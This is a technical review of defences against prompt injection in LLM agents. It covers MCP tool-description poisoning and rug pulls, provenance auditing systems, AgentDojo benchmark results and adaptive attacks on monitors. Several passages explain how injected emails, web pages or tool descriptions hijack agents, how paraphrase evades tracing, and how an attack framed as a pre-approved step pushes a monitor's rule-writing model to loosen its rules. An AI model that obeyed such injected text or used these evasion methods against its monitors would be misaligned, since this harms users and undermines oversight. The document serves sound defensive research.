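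Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose having the database enforce the rule, so that each agent's developer doesn't have to. Every table gets an extra column called `sanitized`. Whatever a user or an agent writes starts as false, and becomes true only after an approved check. An administrator can then set a policy for, say, the table of invoices:

    POLICY OVER invoices
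    CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
    ON FAIL KILL ROW

The FlowGuard system rewrites each query to enforce the policy. If an agent asks for the total owed to each supplier, the rewritten query adds up the amounts, checks every row that contributed to each total, and drops any total that includes an unsanitised row. This applies Denning's rule to table rows instead of variables.

In speed tests with a different policy, FlowGuard added almost no time to most queries. Systems that first record where each result came from had at least ten times as much overhead. Summers and colleagues did not test whether FlowGuard stops prompt injection.

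The policy is only as reliable as the check that sets the mark. Summers and colleagues mention matching text against a pattern as one option. That may be enough for an amount or a date, but it can't establish that a paragraph contains no instructions, so marking free text as sanitised on this basis means trusting whatever the sender wrote. The mark also covers a whole row, so a verified account number and a comment copied from an email would share it if they were in the same row. To mark them separately, the developer would have to keep them in separate tables.

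Two larger gaps remain. An agent usually runs many queries, and unsanitised data can reach a prompt through several intermediate results even if no single query breaks the policy. Data also leaves the database for files, web services and other agents, which track its origin differently or not at all. Until these systems share a way to track origin, a developer can at least keep everything derived from outside text in its own folder and have the agent treat the entire folder as untrusted.

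### Tool descriptions

The planner reads descriptions of the available tools before it writes a plan. FIDES treats these descriptions as trusted, which is reasonable when the agent's developer wrote them. But with MCP, they often come from whoever runs the tool, and the agent's software loads them into the prompt at the start of a session. An instruction hidden in a description can then reach the planner before it has planned any calls, so planning before reading untrusted data doesn't protect against it.

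Such an instruction can also affect tools that other companies run. In an attack called shadowing, a malicious server's description leads the model to misuse a trusted server's tool, for example by redirecting the user's email.

Dongol handles both attacks by treating the descriptions as the first untrusted read. The fence closes at the start of the session and leaves only the tool the user's request needs, such as one that can email a single named recipient. Withdrawing only the malicious server's tools doesn't stop shadowing, because the harmful call goes to a different server. The proof also assumes that ordinary code carries out a trustworthy plan. If the model that read the description chooses the recipient, the fence can block the redirected email but can't ensure that the email goes to the intended recipient.

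A server can pass a security review with a harmless description and later replace it with a malicious one. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull" and reports that current MCP clients don't alert the user when it happens.

COBRA, the system for screen agents described earlier, detects such changes by pinning each description the user approves. It stores a SHA-256 hash of the text, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any character does. If the fingerprint no longer matches, COBRA stops and the user has to approve the new version. It also checks that each call goes to the approved server rather than another server offering a tool of the same name. Zingrillo and colleagues tested five attacks that altered a site or tool description after approval. Four succeeded with the check off, and none succeeded with it on.

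Pinning proves only that the description is the one the user approved, and the user may have missed a malicious instruction in it. A supplier can also change the code without changing the description, or install an update that someone else has compromised. A hash of the description doesn't detect either of these, which *MCP-38* counts as rug pulls.

The invoice assistant avoids poisoned tool descriptions because its developer drew the graph in advance and no model reads those descriptions at runtime. It still depends on the tools' code. If the payment provider's server starts sending money to an account other than the one named in the call, the graph's edges stay the same.

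## Keeping a provenance record that can be audited

Suppose the invoice assistant pays $4,200 on December 2, and a month later Acme says it never sent that invoice. The company's auditor will want to know where the amount came from, what else the assistant had read before paying, why it paid that day, and who allowed an email to influence a payment. An ordinary log of tool calls would show that the assistant read the mailbox and then paid, but not whether the account number came from the register or the email.

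Finding the cause of a failure in such logs is hard. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test on logs of failed multi-agent runs in which the best of three early methods identified the step responsible for the failure 14.2% of the time. A provenance record makes the auditor's job easier because it lists the sources of each argument in each tool call.

### The record for one payment

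The record also has to cover influences that never become arguments. For this payment it might read:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Call | `pay`, run 318, December 2, 2026, 09:14, under graph version 12 and policy version 7 |
| Account | ends in 4471; from the supplier register, looked up with the name "Acme" from the user's request; trusted |
| Amount | $4,200.00; from the extraction model, whose only input was email 1; untrusted |
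| Untrusted reads before the call | email 1 (copy stored, with its hash); no others |
| Branch | "due", because the due date from email 1 (December 1) had passed |
| Exception for the amount | policy rule 3, signed by the finance manager: an emailed amount may enter `pay` if the user approves the exact call |
| Exception for the due date | policy rule 4, signed by the finance manager: an emailed due date may select the branch |
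| Approval | the user, at 09:13, after seeing "Pay $4,200 to Acme's registered account?"; valid once |
| Outcome | monitor allowed the call; bank's reference number |

The account's entry includes the lookup key because the key is part of the account's origin. The due date has its own entry because it isn't an argument to `pay`, so a record organised only by argument would leave it out. The version numbers let the auditor check the call against the rules that applied in December, even if the developer has changed them since.

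The assistant should also log runs that end without a payment. If a forged due date far in the future leaves Acme unpaid, there is no payment call to audit, and the cause can be found only in the record of which branch the run took. The log should also include refused calls, since they may be the only sign of an attack that the monitor stopped.

An exception should add to a value's history without erasing any of it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, describe a monitor called PACT that works this way. Each value v carries a tag

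    π(v) = ⟨O(v), τ(v), B(v)⟩

where O(v) is the set of sources that contributed to v, τ(v) is its trust level, and B(v) lists the checks still outstanding. When values combine, PACT merges their sources and outstanding checks and keeps the lowest trust level. If a trusted procedure s then carries out a check r, the new tag has sources O(v) ∪ {s}, outstanding checks B(v) without r, and a trust level no higher than a set maximum. The result is valid only for particular kinds of argument. After the user's approval, the amount would list both the email and the approval as its sources. An endorsement that merely replaced "untrusted" with "trusted" would lose the email.

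The record also needs protection from later editing, especially if the company that runs the agent could be blamed for the payment. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking calls before they run and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to a model call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems it compared. Tamper-evidence can't correct an entry that was false when it was written.

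*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar ledger for a model's history, including its fine-tuning and deployment. With both ledgers, the auditor could find out which version of the extraction model read the invoice.

The stored email may contain private data, so the company should limit access to the log. The email is also still untrusted text, and if the company uses a model to review its logs, any hidden instruction in the email will reach that model too. The reviewing model should therefore have no privileged tools.

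### Recorded, inferred and declared edges

The reliability of a provenance record depends on how its edges were obtained. *From Agent Traces to Trust* calls an edge *instrumented* if the runtime recorded it during the run, *inferred* if a person or model worked it out later, and *declared* if the agent itself reported it. Declared edges are the least reliable, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use.

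A runtime that enforces the graph can record nearly everything the auditor needs. When it passes the account from the register to `pay`, it can log that edge. It can also record that the extraction model received only email 1. If there are no undeclared channels, the auditor can then rule out every other source for the amount without knowing how the model arrived at $4,200.

In an ordinary agent loop, the same recorder would list every earlier message as a possible source of every argument, and more detailed logging wouldn't narrow the list. The survey notes that an ordinary log already shows what each step received, but finding out which inputs affected the outcome takes other methods, such as replaying the run with one input removed. It recommends that developers focus on making runs replayable instead of logging every token. Without replay, the auditor can tell that the assistant read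 the email before paying, but not whether it would have acted differently without the email.

Most agents don't enforce a dataflow graph, so an auditor has to reconstruct one from a trace of the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. The reconstructed graph is supposed to show the path data took in one particular run, whereas a graph extracted from source code shows every path it might take.

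### Why reconstruction is hard

Searching the earlier text for each argument doesn't reliably identify its source. If the email gives the total as "four thousand two hundred dollars", or in another language, the search misses it because the call contains only the number 4200. If 4,200 appears in both the email and a purchase order, the search finds both but doesn't show which one the model used. The search also finds nothing when a text affects only a decision, as the due date does.

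Attackers can exploit this. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026), a hidden instruction on a web page tells a research agent to rewrite a confidential patient note in polished analyst language and include it in its report. The report then reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without quoting the note.

An analyst can trace a value through ordinary software from one memory location to the next, but can't trace a word in a language model's output back to a sentence in the prompt in the same way. Four recent systems try to recover the missing dataflow edges, using either the agent's own report or another model's judgment.

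### Agent-Sentry: asking the agent for its sources

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) has the agent report its sources as it works. It adds fields to every tool where the model must state each argument's source and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes these fields before the tool runs and, for each reported source, draws an edge labelled with the argument's name. If the invoice assistant ran as an ordinary loop, its reports might produce one edge from the register to the account and another from the mailbox to the amount.

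The model that produces these reports may be following an injected instruction, so ordinary code checks them. If a report lists the user's request as the source of the account, the account has to appear in that request. The code also searches all earlier untrusted results for each value, whatever source the report lists. If the listed source doesn't exist in the run, Agent-Sentry marks it as unknown and treats it as hostile. These checks work best for copied values. A value that the model derived may not match any earlier text, so Agent-Sentry has to rely more on the model's report.

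Agent-Sentry also counts how many consecutive untrusted reads a value passed through. A value from a trusted source has depth 0, and a value from an untrusted read has depth 1 plus the greatest depth among that read's arguments. If Acme's email contains a link and the assistant takes the amount from the linked page, the amount has depth 2, because the page's address also came from an untrusted read. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of 2 or more as a sign that an attacker is hiding the origin of an instruction. But honest suppliers also send links to their invoices, so it makes sense that depth is only one of the 17 features in Agent-Sentry's classifier.

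The classifier learns from earlier runs and allows or blocks most calls. Unclear cases go to a list of known values and, if necessary, to a model that compares the call with the user's request. A second version of Agent-Sentry replaces the classifier with rules built from eleven hand-written tests. The results depend heavily on the data used to fit and test it:

| Data | Classifier: attacks blocked | Classifier: legitimate runs allowed | Rules: attacks blocked | Rules: legitimate runs allowed |
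|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted and tested on separate parts of a new suite (5,380 runs) | 96.8% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Fitted on the new suite, tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn (670 runs) | 90.9% | 64.4% | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Fitted and tested on separate parts of the 670 runs (classifier also saw a tenth of the new suite) | 91.2% | 69.1% | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Fitted and tested on the same 670 runs | not tested | not tested | 94.3% | 95.1% |

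The paper's headline figures for AgentDojo and AgentDyn come from the last row, where Agent-Sentry had already seen every run in the test. The third row is a better guide to how it handles new requests. Many AgentDojo users tell the agent to take a payment's details from a file, and Agent-Sentry has trouble distinguishing these legitimate payments from attacks.

These tests measured whether Agent-Sentry blocked the right calls, not whether the reported sources were correct. The block rate stayed between 90.8% and 92.3% across three styles of injection, but none was designed to make the model misreport its sources. An auditor would need to know how often the edges are correct, which has rarely been measured. PACT, one of the exceptions, infers sources by matching text, applying simple rules and using a model for the remaining cases. On 20 real tools, it got the provenance right 77.4% of the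 time. Given perfect provenance, it made no mistakes in Fan and colleagues' diagnostic tests. Its rules for using provenance therefore seem sound, but more than a fifth of the provenance in an automatically produced record could be wrong.

### NeuroTaint: tracing influence after the run

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to examine a trace after the run has ended. It can't stop a payment, but it can afford slower methods, and it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its sources. It labels whatever the agent reads from untrusted sources and keeps the labels with anything the agent stores in memory, so it can connect a report to a document from a session several days earlier. For each privileged call, it then looks for the source's content in the arguments, in four stages:

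1. It searches for a random marker that it had added to the source's text when the agent read it.
2. It looks for sequences of characters that the source and the argument share.
3. It compares their meanings, using numerical representations of the two texts.
4. It repeats the comparison for small pieces of the source, because one malicious paragraph may hardly affect the overall meaning of a long page.

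If all four stages fail, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source's text in the agent's history with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call.

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues wrote TaintBench, a suite of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text influences a privileged call in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint found 187 of these cases and raised 16 false alarms. It caught all 75 cases in which a marker, shared wording or a matching piece of a long source revealed the influence. It caught 75 of the 85 that required comparing meaning and 37 of the 40 in which the text affected only the decision. Most misses involved repeated paraphrasing, and most false alarms involved an argument that was merely on the same topic as the source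 or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

FIDES, the labelling system described earlier, found 108 of the 200 cases and raised 106 false alarms. These figures don't fairly measure its value as a defense, because its labels are meant to flag possible influence whether or not it occurred. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because of how it was connected to them.

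NeuroTaint's test of decisions is its least certain part. A model predicts what the agent would have done without a given source and rates its own confidence in that prediction. The test also removes only one source at a time, so it can miss a cause. If two forged emails both say that Acme's invoice is due today, the assistant would still pay if either one were removed, so the test could find that neither email caused the payment.

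### AgentArmor and AuthGraph: checking a reconstructed graph

AgentArmor (Wang, Liu and colleagues, *AGENTARMOR*, 2025) reconstructs the graph while the agent is running, so it can block a call. Before each tool call, a model reads the trace and identifies the earlier prompts and results that led to the choice of tool and to each argument. AgentArmor turns these dependencies into control and data edges. It uses a register of tools to add effects that don't appear in the trace, such as the folder a program creates when it downloads a code repository. It then passes labels along the edges and stops the run if untrusted data reaches a call that requires trusted data.

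On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced successful attacks from 41% to 3%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 72%. It took about 21 seconds, roughly 70% of which was spent building the graph. The main weakness is that the model that draws the edges also reads the attacker's text. An injected email could cause it to record that a new account number came from the user, and the label check would then approve the payment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully guarantee the model's reasoning and that attackers may be able to bypass it.

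Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, describe AuthGraph, a later system with the same first author. A model builds a graph of the run from the full trace, including any injected text, and the design accepts that an attacker may fool this model. A separate planner, which receives only the user's request and the list of tools, writes a second graph showing which calls the task should need and which tool's output may supply each sensitive argument. A checker then compares the two graphs.

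For the invoice assistant, the planner's graph would require the account number to come from the register. If an injected email gets the agent to use a different account, the graph builder might be fooled into recording the register as the source of the new number. The checker searches the register's actual output for that exact number and finds no match, regardless of what the builder recorded.

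With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, the attack success rate fell from 39% to 2%, and task completion fell from 53% to 51%. Without the check on argument sources, 18% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded.

AuthGraph still relies on models. When an exact search finds no match, a model judges whether the value could have come from the permitted source. Exact matching avoids only about 60% of these model calls. The checker also takes its list of tool calls from the builder's graph, so it might miss any call the builder left out. Taking the list from the runtime's log would close this gap. If a task depends on what the agent finds, the planner reads the tool's result before it extends its graph. An attacker could use that result to influence the planner,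 though a list of permitted tools limits the damage.

### A correct record of a wrong payment

*Auditable Agents* argues that no agent can be accountable without auditability. But even a complete and accurate record may leave the auditor's main question unanswered. If the $4,200 invoice was forged, the record of its payment would look the same as if the invoice were genuine. In both cases, it would show that the account came from the register, the amount came from an email, the exceptions were in force, and the user approved the call.

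The reconstruction methods have the same difficulty. Sequeira and Iqbal say that Agent-Sentry won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one. AuthGraph's scope excludes attacks that corrupt the source a value is supposed to come from, because both graphs would then agree.

The record does help the auditor limit the damage. It shows that the payment depended on a single unverified email, and the auditor can search the log for every other payment that relied on the same sender. To decide whether the amount was right, the auditor needs evidence from outside the email, such as a matching purchase order, a delivery note or a phone call to Acme. The survey therefore distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it, since a false statement can cause a payment without justifying it.

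A record can include such evidence if the assistant collects it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds graphs that link an agent's conclusions to the actions, files and checks behind them, because reviewers who see only a list of events still have to work out which ones matter. For the invoice, the most useful extra entry would be "no purchase order found for this amount", which the assistant can write only if its graph includes a step that looks for a purchase order.

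It can be just as hard to tell whether the user wanted the payment. Most of AgentArmor's failures came from users telling the agent to follow a document's instructions, the same kind of request that defeated SIEVE. A perfect record would trace the resulting action to the document, and the decision to obey the document to the user. But the graph wouldn't show whether the user meant the request to cover the attacker's instruction.

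Similarly, the approval entry proves that the user saw "Pay $4,200 to Acme's registered account?" and agreed, but not that they compared the amount with anything. If the record also shows that they approved thirty payments in two minutes, the auditor has good reason to doubt that they compared the amounts.

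## Testing the pipeline and counting the tasks it loses

A provenance record explains payments that the invoice assistant has already made. To find out how the assistant would behave under attack, the developer has to attack it and count how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks it still completes.

### AgentDojo

Most researchers who built the agents described so far tested them on AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four applications with working tools and invented data. Each application has user tasks, such as paying the bill in a particular file, and attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The suite pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same application.

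| Application | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo has grown since then. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a total of over 900 pairs, so two papers that report AgentDojo scores may have used different tests.

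The attack text goes wherever an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. In the standard wording, the attacker tells the model that it must carry out the attacker's goal before the user's task. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

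The suite produces three scores. Utility without attacks is the share of user tasks the agent completes. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a simple defense in which GPT-4o chose the tools it needed before reading any untrusted text and had no access to the rest. This lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of the pairs, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack, so restricting tools alone can't prevent it.

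### A test procedure

A pipeline like the invoice assistant's has several controls, and one pass through a test suite won't reveal which of them does the work. A more useful procedure is:

1. Run every legitimate task without attacks, first in an ordinary agent loop and then in the full pipeline. The difference is what the pipeline costs.
2. Give the agent each attacker goal as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, its resistance to the attack means nothing.
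3. Before looking at any results, sort the pairs into those where the plan could never carry out the attack and those where it could.
4. Run every pair with all the controls on, then switch off one control at a time.
5. Read the log of every successful attack and a sample of the failed ones.
6. Repeat the runs, and work out how much the numbers could vary by chance.
7. Rewrite the attacks with full knowledge of the pipeline and run them again.

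Step 3 matters because the mix of attacks in a test can inflate the share that the assistant resists. In the invoice assistant's graph, an injected email can't forward the mailbox or change the account number, because no edge allows it. The email can still supply a false amount or a forged due date through existing edges. If a tester runs 98 attacks that the graph blocks and two that it allows, the assistant will resist at least 98% of them even with every limit on the amount and the date switched off.

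Odersky and colleagues show why step 4 is necessary. In their test suite, which contains secret files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injection attacks without their type system, so those runs give no evidence that the types stopped anything. The types did make a difference when the user's prompt itself asked for secrets. Without them, two of 11 such requests succeeded against Sonnet and eight of 11 against MiniMax M2.5, a weaker model, but none succeeded against either model with the types on.

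Step 5 catches scoring errors. Costa and colleagues read the logs of 12 attacks that AgentDojo's checks had counted as successful against one of the planners they tested, and judged that none had succeeded. In other tests, the checks counted calls that the monitor had blocked. Legitimate tasks can also pass by luck. One task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent passed by changing the password after seeing only a large amount, without reading the transaction's description.

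### Attacks stopped by the plan and by the policy

Garby and colleagues followed much of this procedure to test the agent they wrote in LLMbda. They paired AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with its nine attacker goals and ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models, GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5. They also reran CaMeL on two of the models, with its policies off and on.

The plan alone should stop the attack in 97 of the 144 pairs. In the other 47, the plan contains everything the attack needs, so something else has to stop it.

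| Agent and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks resisted, plan rules them out | Attacks resisted, plan could carry them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 139 of 141 |
| LLMbda agent, Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| LLMbda agent, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| Same, no endorsement, Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
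| Same, no endorsement, MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 291 of 291 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 98 of 99 | 141 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 240 of 241 | 138 of 141 |
| CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 97 of 97 | 134 of 134 |
| CaMeL, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 216 of 216 | 141 of 141 |

With endorsement allowed, the attacker succeeded in two of the LLMbda agent's 1,296 attacked runs. Both were instances of the case described earlier, where the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on.

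That comparison somewhat favors LLMbda, since its agent enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. Endorsement also accounts for part of the gap. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file, which it can't do without endorsing them, so at most nine of the 48 runs depend directly on endorsement. Without endorsement, the agent completed six fewer runs with Qwen and five fewer with MiMo. It still completed 26 with MiMo, compared with CaMeL's 18, and the looser policies may explain much of the remaining gap.

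Garby and colleagues did not run the version without endorsement on GPT-5.2, the only model on which an attack had succeeded. Of the 1,728 attacked CaMeL runs that a full comparison would need, 518 have no security result. All but seven of these belong to the group that the plan rules out, so the results for the harder group are nearly complete. The figures for CaMeL's utility under attack are less reliable. With policies off, they rest on only 135 of 432 runs for GPT-5.2 and 144 of 432 for MiMo. CaMeL appeared to complete slightly more tasks under attack than without, which is probably noise.

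The most surprising result in the table is that CaMeL, with policies off, resisted 279 of the 282 attacks that its plans could have carried out. That left three successful attacks in this group for the policies to prevent, and turning the policies on reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half.

The policies are still worth having because attackers can also supply false data. AgentDojo's standard attacks are instructions, and in CaMeL the only model that reads them has no tools. An attacker who understood this would write a false account number instead.

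*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a July test of two kinds of attack, injected instructions and false data. Injected instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of cases against an agent with no added defense, so they were hardly useful for telling a good defense from a useless one. False data succeeded in 23.1% of cases against CaMeL with its normal policies, which track values but not branches, and never succeeded against its strict mode, which tracks both. Every other defense let through between 22.2% and 50.0% of the false-data attacks. According to the paper, writing complete policies is much harder in real deployments than in a test suite.

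The developer of the invoice assistant should test mostly with forged invoices that contain no instructions. STEER-Bench takes a similar approach to branches.

### FIDES, TypeGuard and TACIT

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025, mostly with GPT-4o. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but they separate two sources of lost tasks that other studies combine. On banking tasks without attacks, an ordinary loop completed 98.8%. FIDES completed 65.0% with its policy checks off and 52.5% with them on. Hiding data behind variable names lowered completion by about 34 percentage points, and the checks lowered it by another 12.5. Adding the same checks to the ordinary loop reduced its completion rate to 37.5%.

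A better model makes fewer mistakes with variables, so it completes some of the tasks that a weaker model loses, but it can't complete tasks that the policy forbids. On the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an early reasoning model.

Zhou and colleagues tested TypeGuard on the 21 Slack tasks. With GPT-5.4 and no policies, an early version of TypeGuard and CaMeL each completed 15 tasks. Turning policies on reduced this to eight for TypeGuard and seven for CaMeL. Zhou and colleagues attributed the loss to tasks that no safe policy would allow, such as forwarding the contents of an untrusted channel to a user whom the channel mentions. In later tests with four models and policies on, TypeGuard completed eight to ten tasks and CaMeL completed four to six.

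The attacks in those later tests were too weak to test the policies. Both systems resisted all 105 pairs with every model, even with policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran another test in which they forced the compromise instead of relying on an injection to cause it. This test gave much better evidence that the policies work, because TypeGuard resisted all 735 attacks per model with policies on and between 425 and 621 with policies off.

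Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on all four applications with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. In 963 runs with each model, AgentDojo counted no successful attacks with Gemini and one with o4-mini. In that case, the user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and an attacker had recommended another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and the check found the other hotel's name in the answer. The researchers did not run the same tests with the type checks off, so the models' own resistance may account for much of the result.

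| Agent | Applications | Models | Runs per pair | Tasks completed with controls on, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | banking | three, 2025–26 | 3 | 65–75% |
| FIDES | all four | GPT-4o | 5 | 41–59% |
| TypeGuard, early version | Slack | GPT-5.4 | 1 | 38% |
| TACIT | all four | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini | 1 | 40–69%, apparently under attack |

The agents weren't doing the same work, so the last column doesn't rank them. Paying bills and forwarding Slack messages are subject to different policies, each team wrote its own policies, and the models differ. The definition of a completed task also varies. TACIT's banking score with Gemini was 56.94%, or 82 out of 144, so it must come from the attacked pairs rather than the 16 tasks run once without attacks.

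Which agent scores higher can also change within a single table. With Gemini, TACIT completed 64% of travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1%, according to the scores that Odersky and colleagues took from the CaMeL paper. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed 81% of workspace tasks and TACIT completed 53%. A fair comparison requires running both agents with the same model, tasks, attacks and policies. Garby and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues reran CaMeL themselves, but researchers usually know how to get better results from their own agent than from someone else's.

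### How much a perfect score supports

With two of the three models, the LLMbda agent resisted all 141 attacks that its plans could have carried out. An agent with a real weakness could get the same score by luck, so this result doesn't guarantee security.

The 141 runs cover only 47 different pairs, each tried three times. If the agent resists an attack once, it will probably resist the same attack again, so the repeats add little. Garby and colleagues therefore base their interval on the 47 pairs. They use the Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown rate. When all n cases succeed, its lower end at 95% confidence is

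    n / (n + 3.84)

where 3.84 is 1.96², and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. With n = 47, the result is 92.4%. The perfect score is therefore compatible with a weakness that lets through about one attack in 13.

| Different pairs, all resisted | Resistance rate the score supports |
|---|---|
| 47 | at least 92.4% |
| 97 | at least 96.2% |
| 380 | at least 99.0% |
| 3,840 | at least 99.9% |

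Even 92.4% may be too high, because the formula treats the 47 pairs as independent when they share the same 16 tasks and nine attacker goals. It also treats them as a random sample of the attacks that matter, whereas a real attacker looks for one that works and can keep trying. An agent that had a 92.4% chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, would resist all 20 of 20 attempts only about a fifth of the time.

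Utility scores need the same care. The LLMbda agent succeeded in 36 of 48 runs, which covered 16 tasks, and the 95% interval for its success rate is 56% to 94%. For CaMeL with policies on, the interval is 11% to 64%. The intervals overlap slightly, but both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. Garby and colleagues also say that their agent matches CaMeL with policies off, to within the intervals, but with intervals this wide, a difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points could go unnoticed.

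The interval applies to whatever depends on a model's behavior, such as whether the extraction model returns the right total when an invoice lists two. It doesn't apply to a rule that ordinary code enforces on every call. If the account number can come only from the supplier register, no email can change it, and this doesn't depend on how many attacks fail in testing. Tests of such a rule look for bugs and undeclared channels, and a single successful attack shows that something is broken.

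### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows which defense the agent uses and changes the attack until it works. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a fixed set of attacks would not be enough, because it is easy to build a defense that stops a particular attack and little else. Their example was repeating the user's request after each tool result, which worked well against their attacks, but an attacker could inject a command to ignore later instructions.

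*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. According to the summary in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and human attackers reached 100%. Defenses that repeat the user's request or mark off untrusted text failed more than 95% of the time.

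Those defenses all work inside the prompt or the model. Attackers can also get past them more often just by trying repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding environments, where the attack success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Monitors, labels and fixed plans work outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers had tested these defenses almost entirely on fixed attacks, just as they had tested the defenses that later failed. In June, the team attacked Progent, whose monitor checks each tool call against a list of rules. A model writes the rules from the user's request and may loosen them as the agent reads tool results, so an attacker can target that model. The adaptive attack presents the harmful action as a routine step that the user has already approved, to try to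 get the model to change the rules to allow it.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Narisetty and colleagues used the first eight user tasks from three of AgentDojo's applications, with all the attacker goals, and ran everything three times.

| Attack success rate | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
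| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

But the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one, so it was not adapted very well. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording meant for Progent's model also made the agent less likely to obey. A real attacker would use whichever version worked better. Choosing the better attack for each application gives a mean success rate of 4.8%, and choosing it for each pair could raise that further but not lower it. The workspace tasks also lower the mean without testing Progent, because the agent ignored those injections even with no defense. On banking and Slack alone, Progent lowered the standard attack's success rate from 38.7% to 6.4%.

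There are other reasons for caution. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a single attack by hand and did not optimise it. They also left out attacks that use only the tools the rules already allow, which are the obvious way around a monitor. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind. They acknowledge the limits of the test and say that the result doesn't establish that defenses outside the model are harder to beat.

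*AutoDojo* (2026) automates the search. It improves its injections over six rounds against the defense being tested. The defenses include Progent and DRIFT, which uses a model to check each action against a plan. *AutoDojo* also compares its attacks with four earlier adaptive methods, giving each method the same number of attempts. That number is smaller than the earlier methods' developers had used, so the comparison probably understates what those methods can do.

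The developer can test the invoice assistant without searching for emails that fool the extraction model. That model can return only an amount and a due date, so the developer can replace it with a few lines of code that return the values an attacker would most want, such as the highest amount the limit allows and today's date. No email can do more harm through that edge, however many times the attacker tries, so the risk from that edge is acceptable if the company can tolerate the resulting payments.
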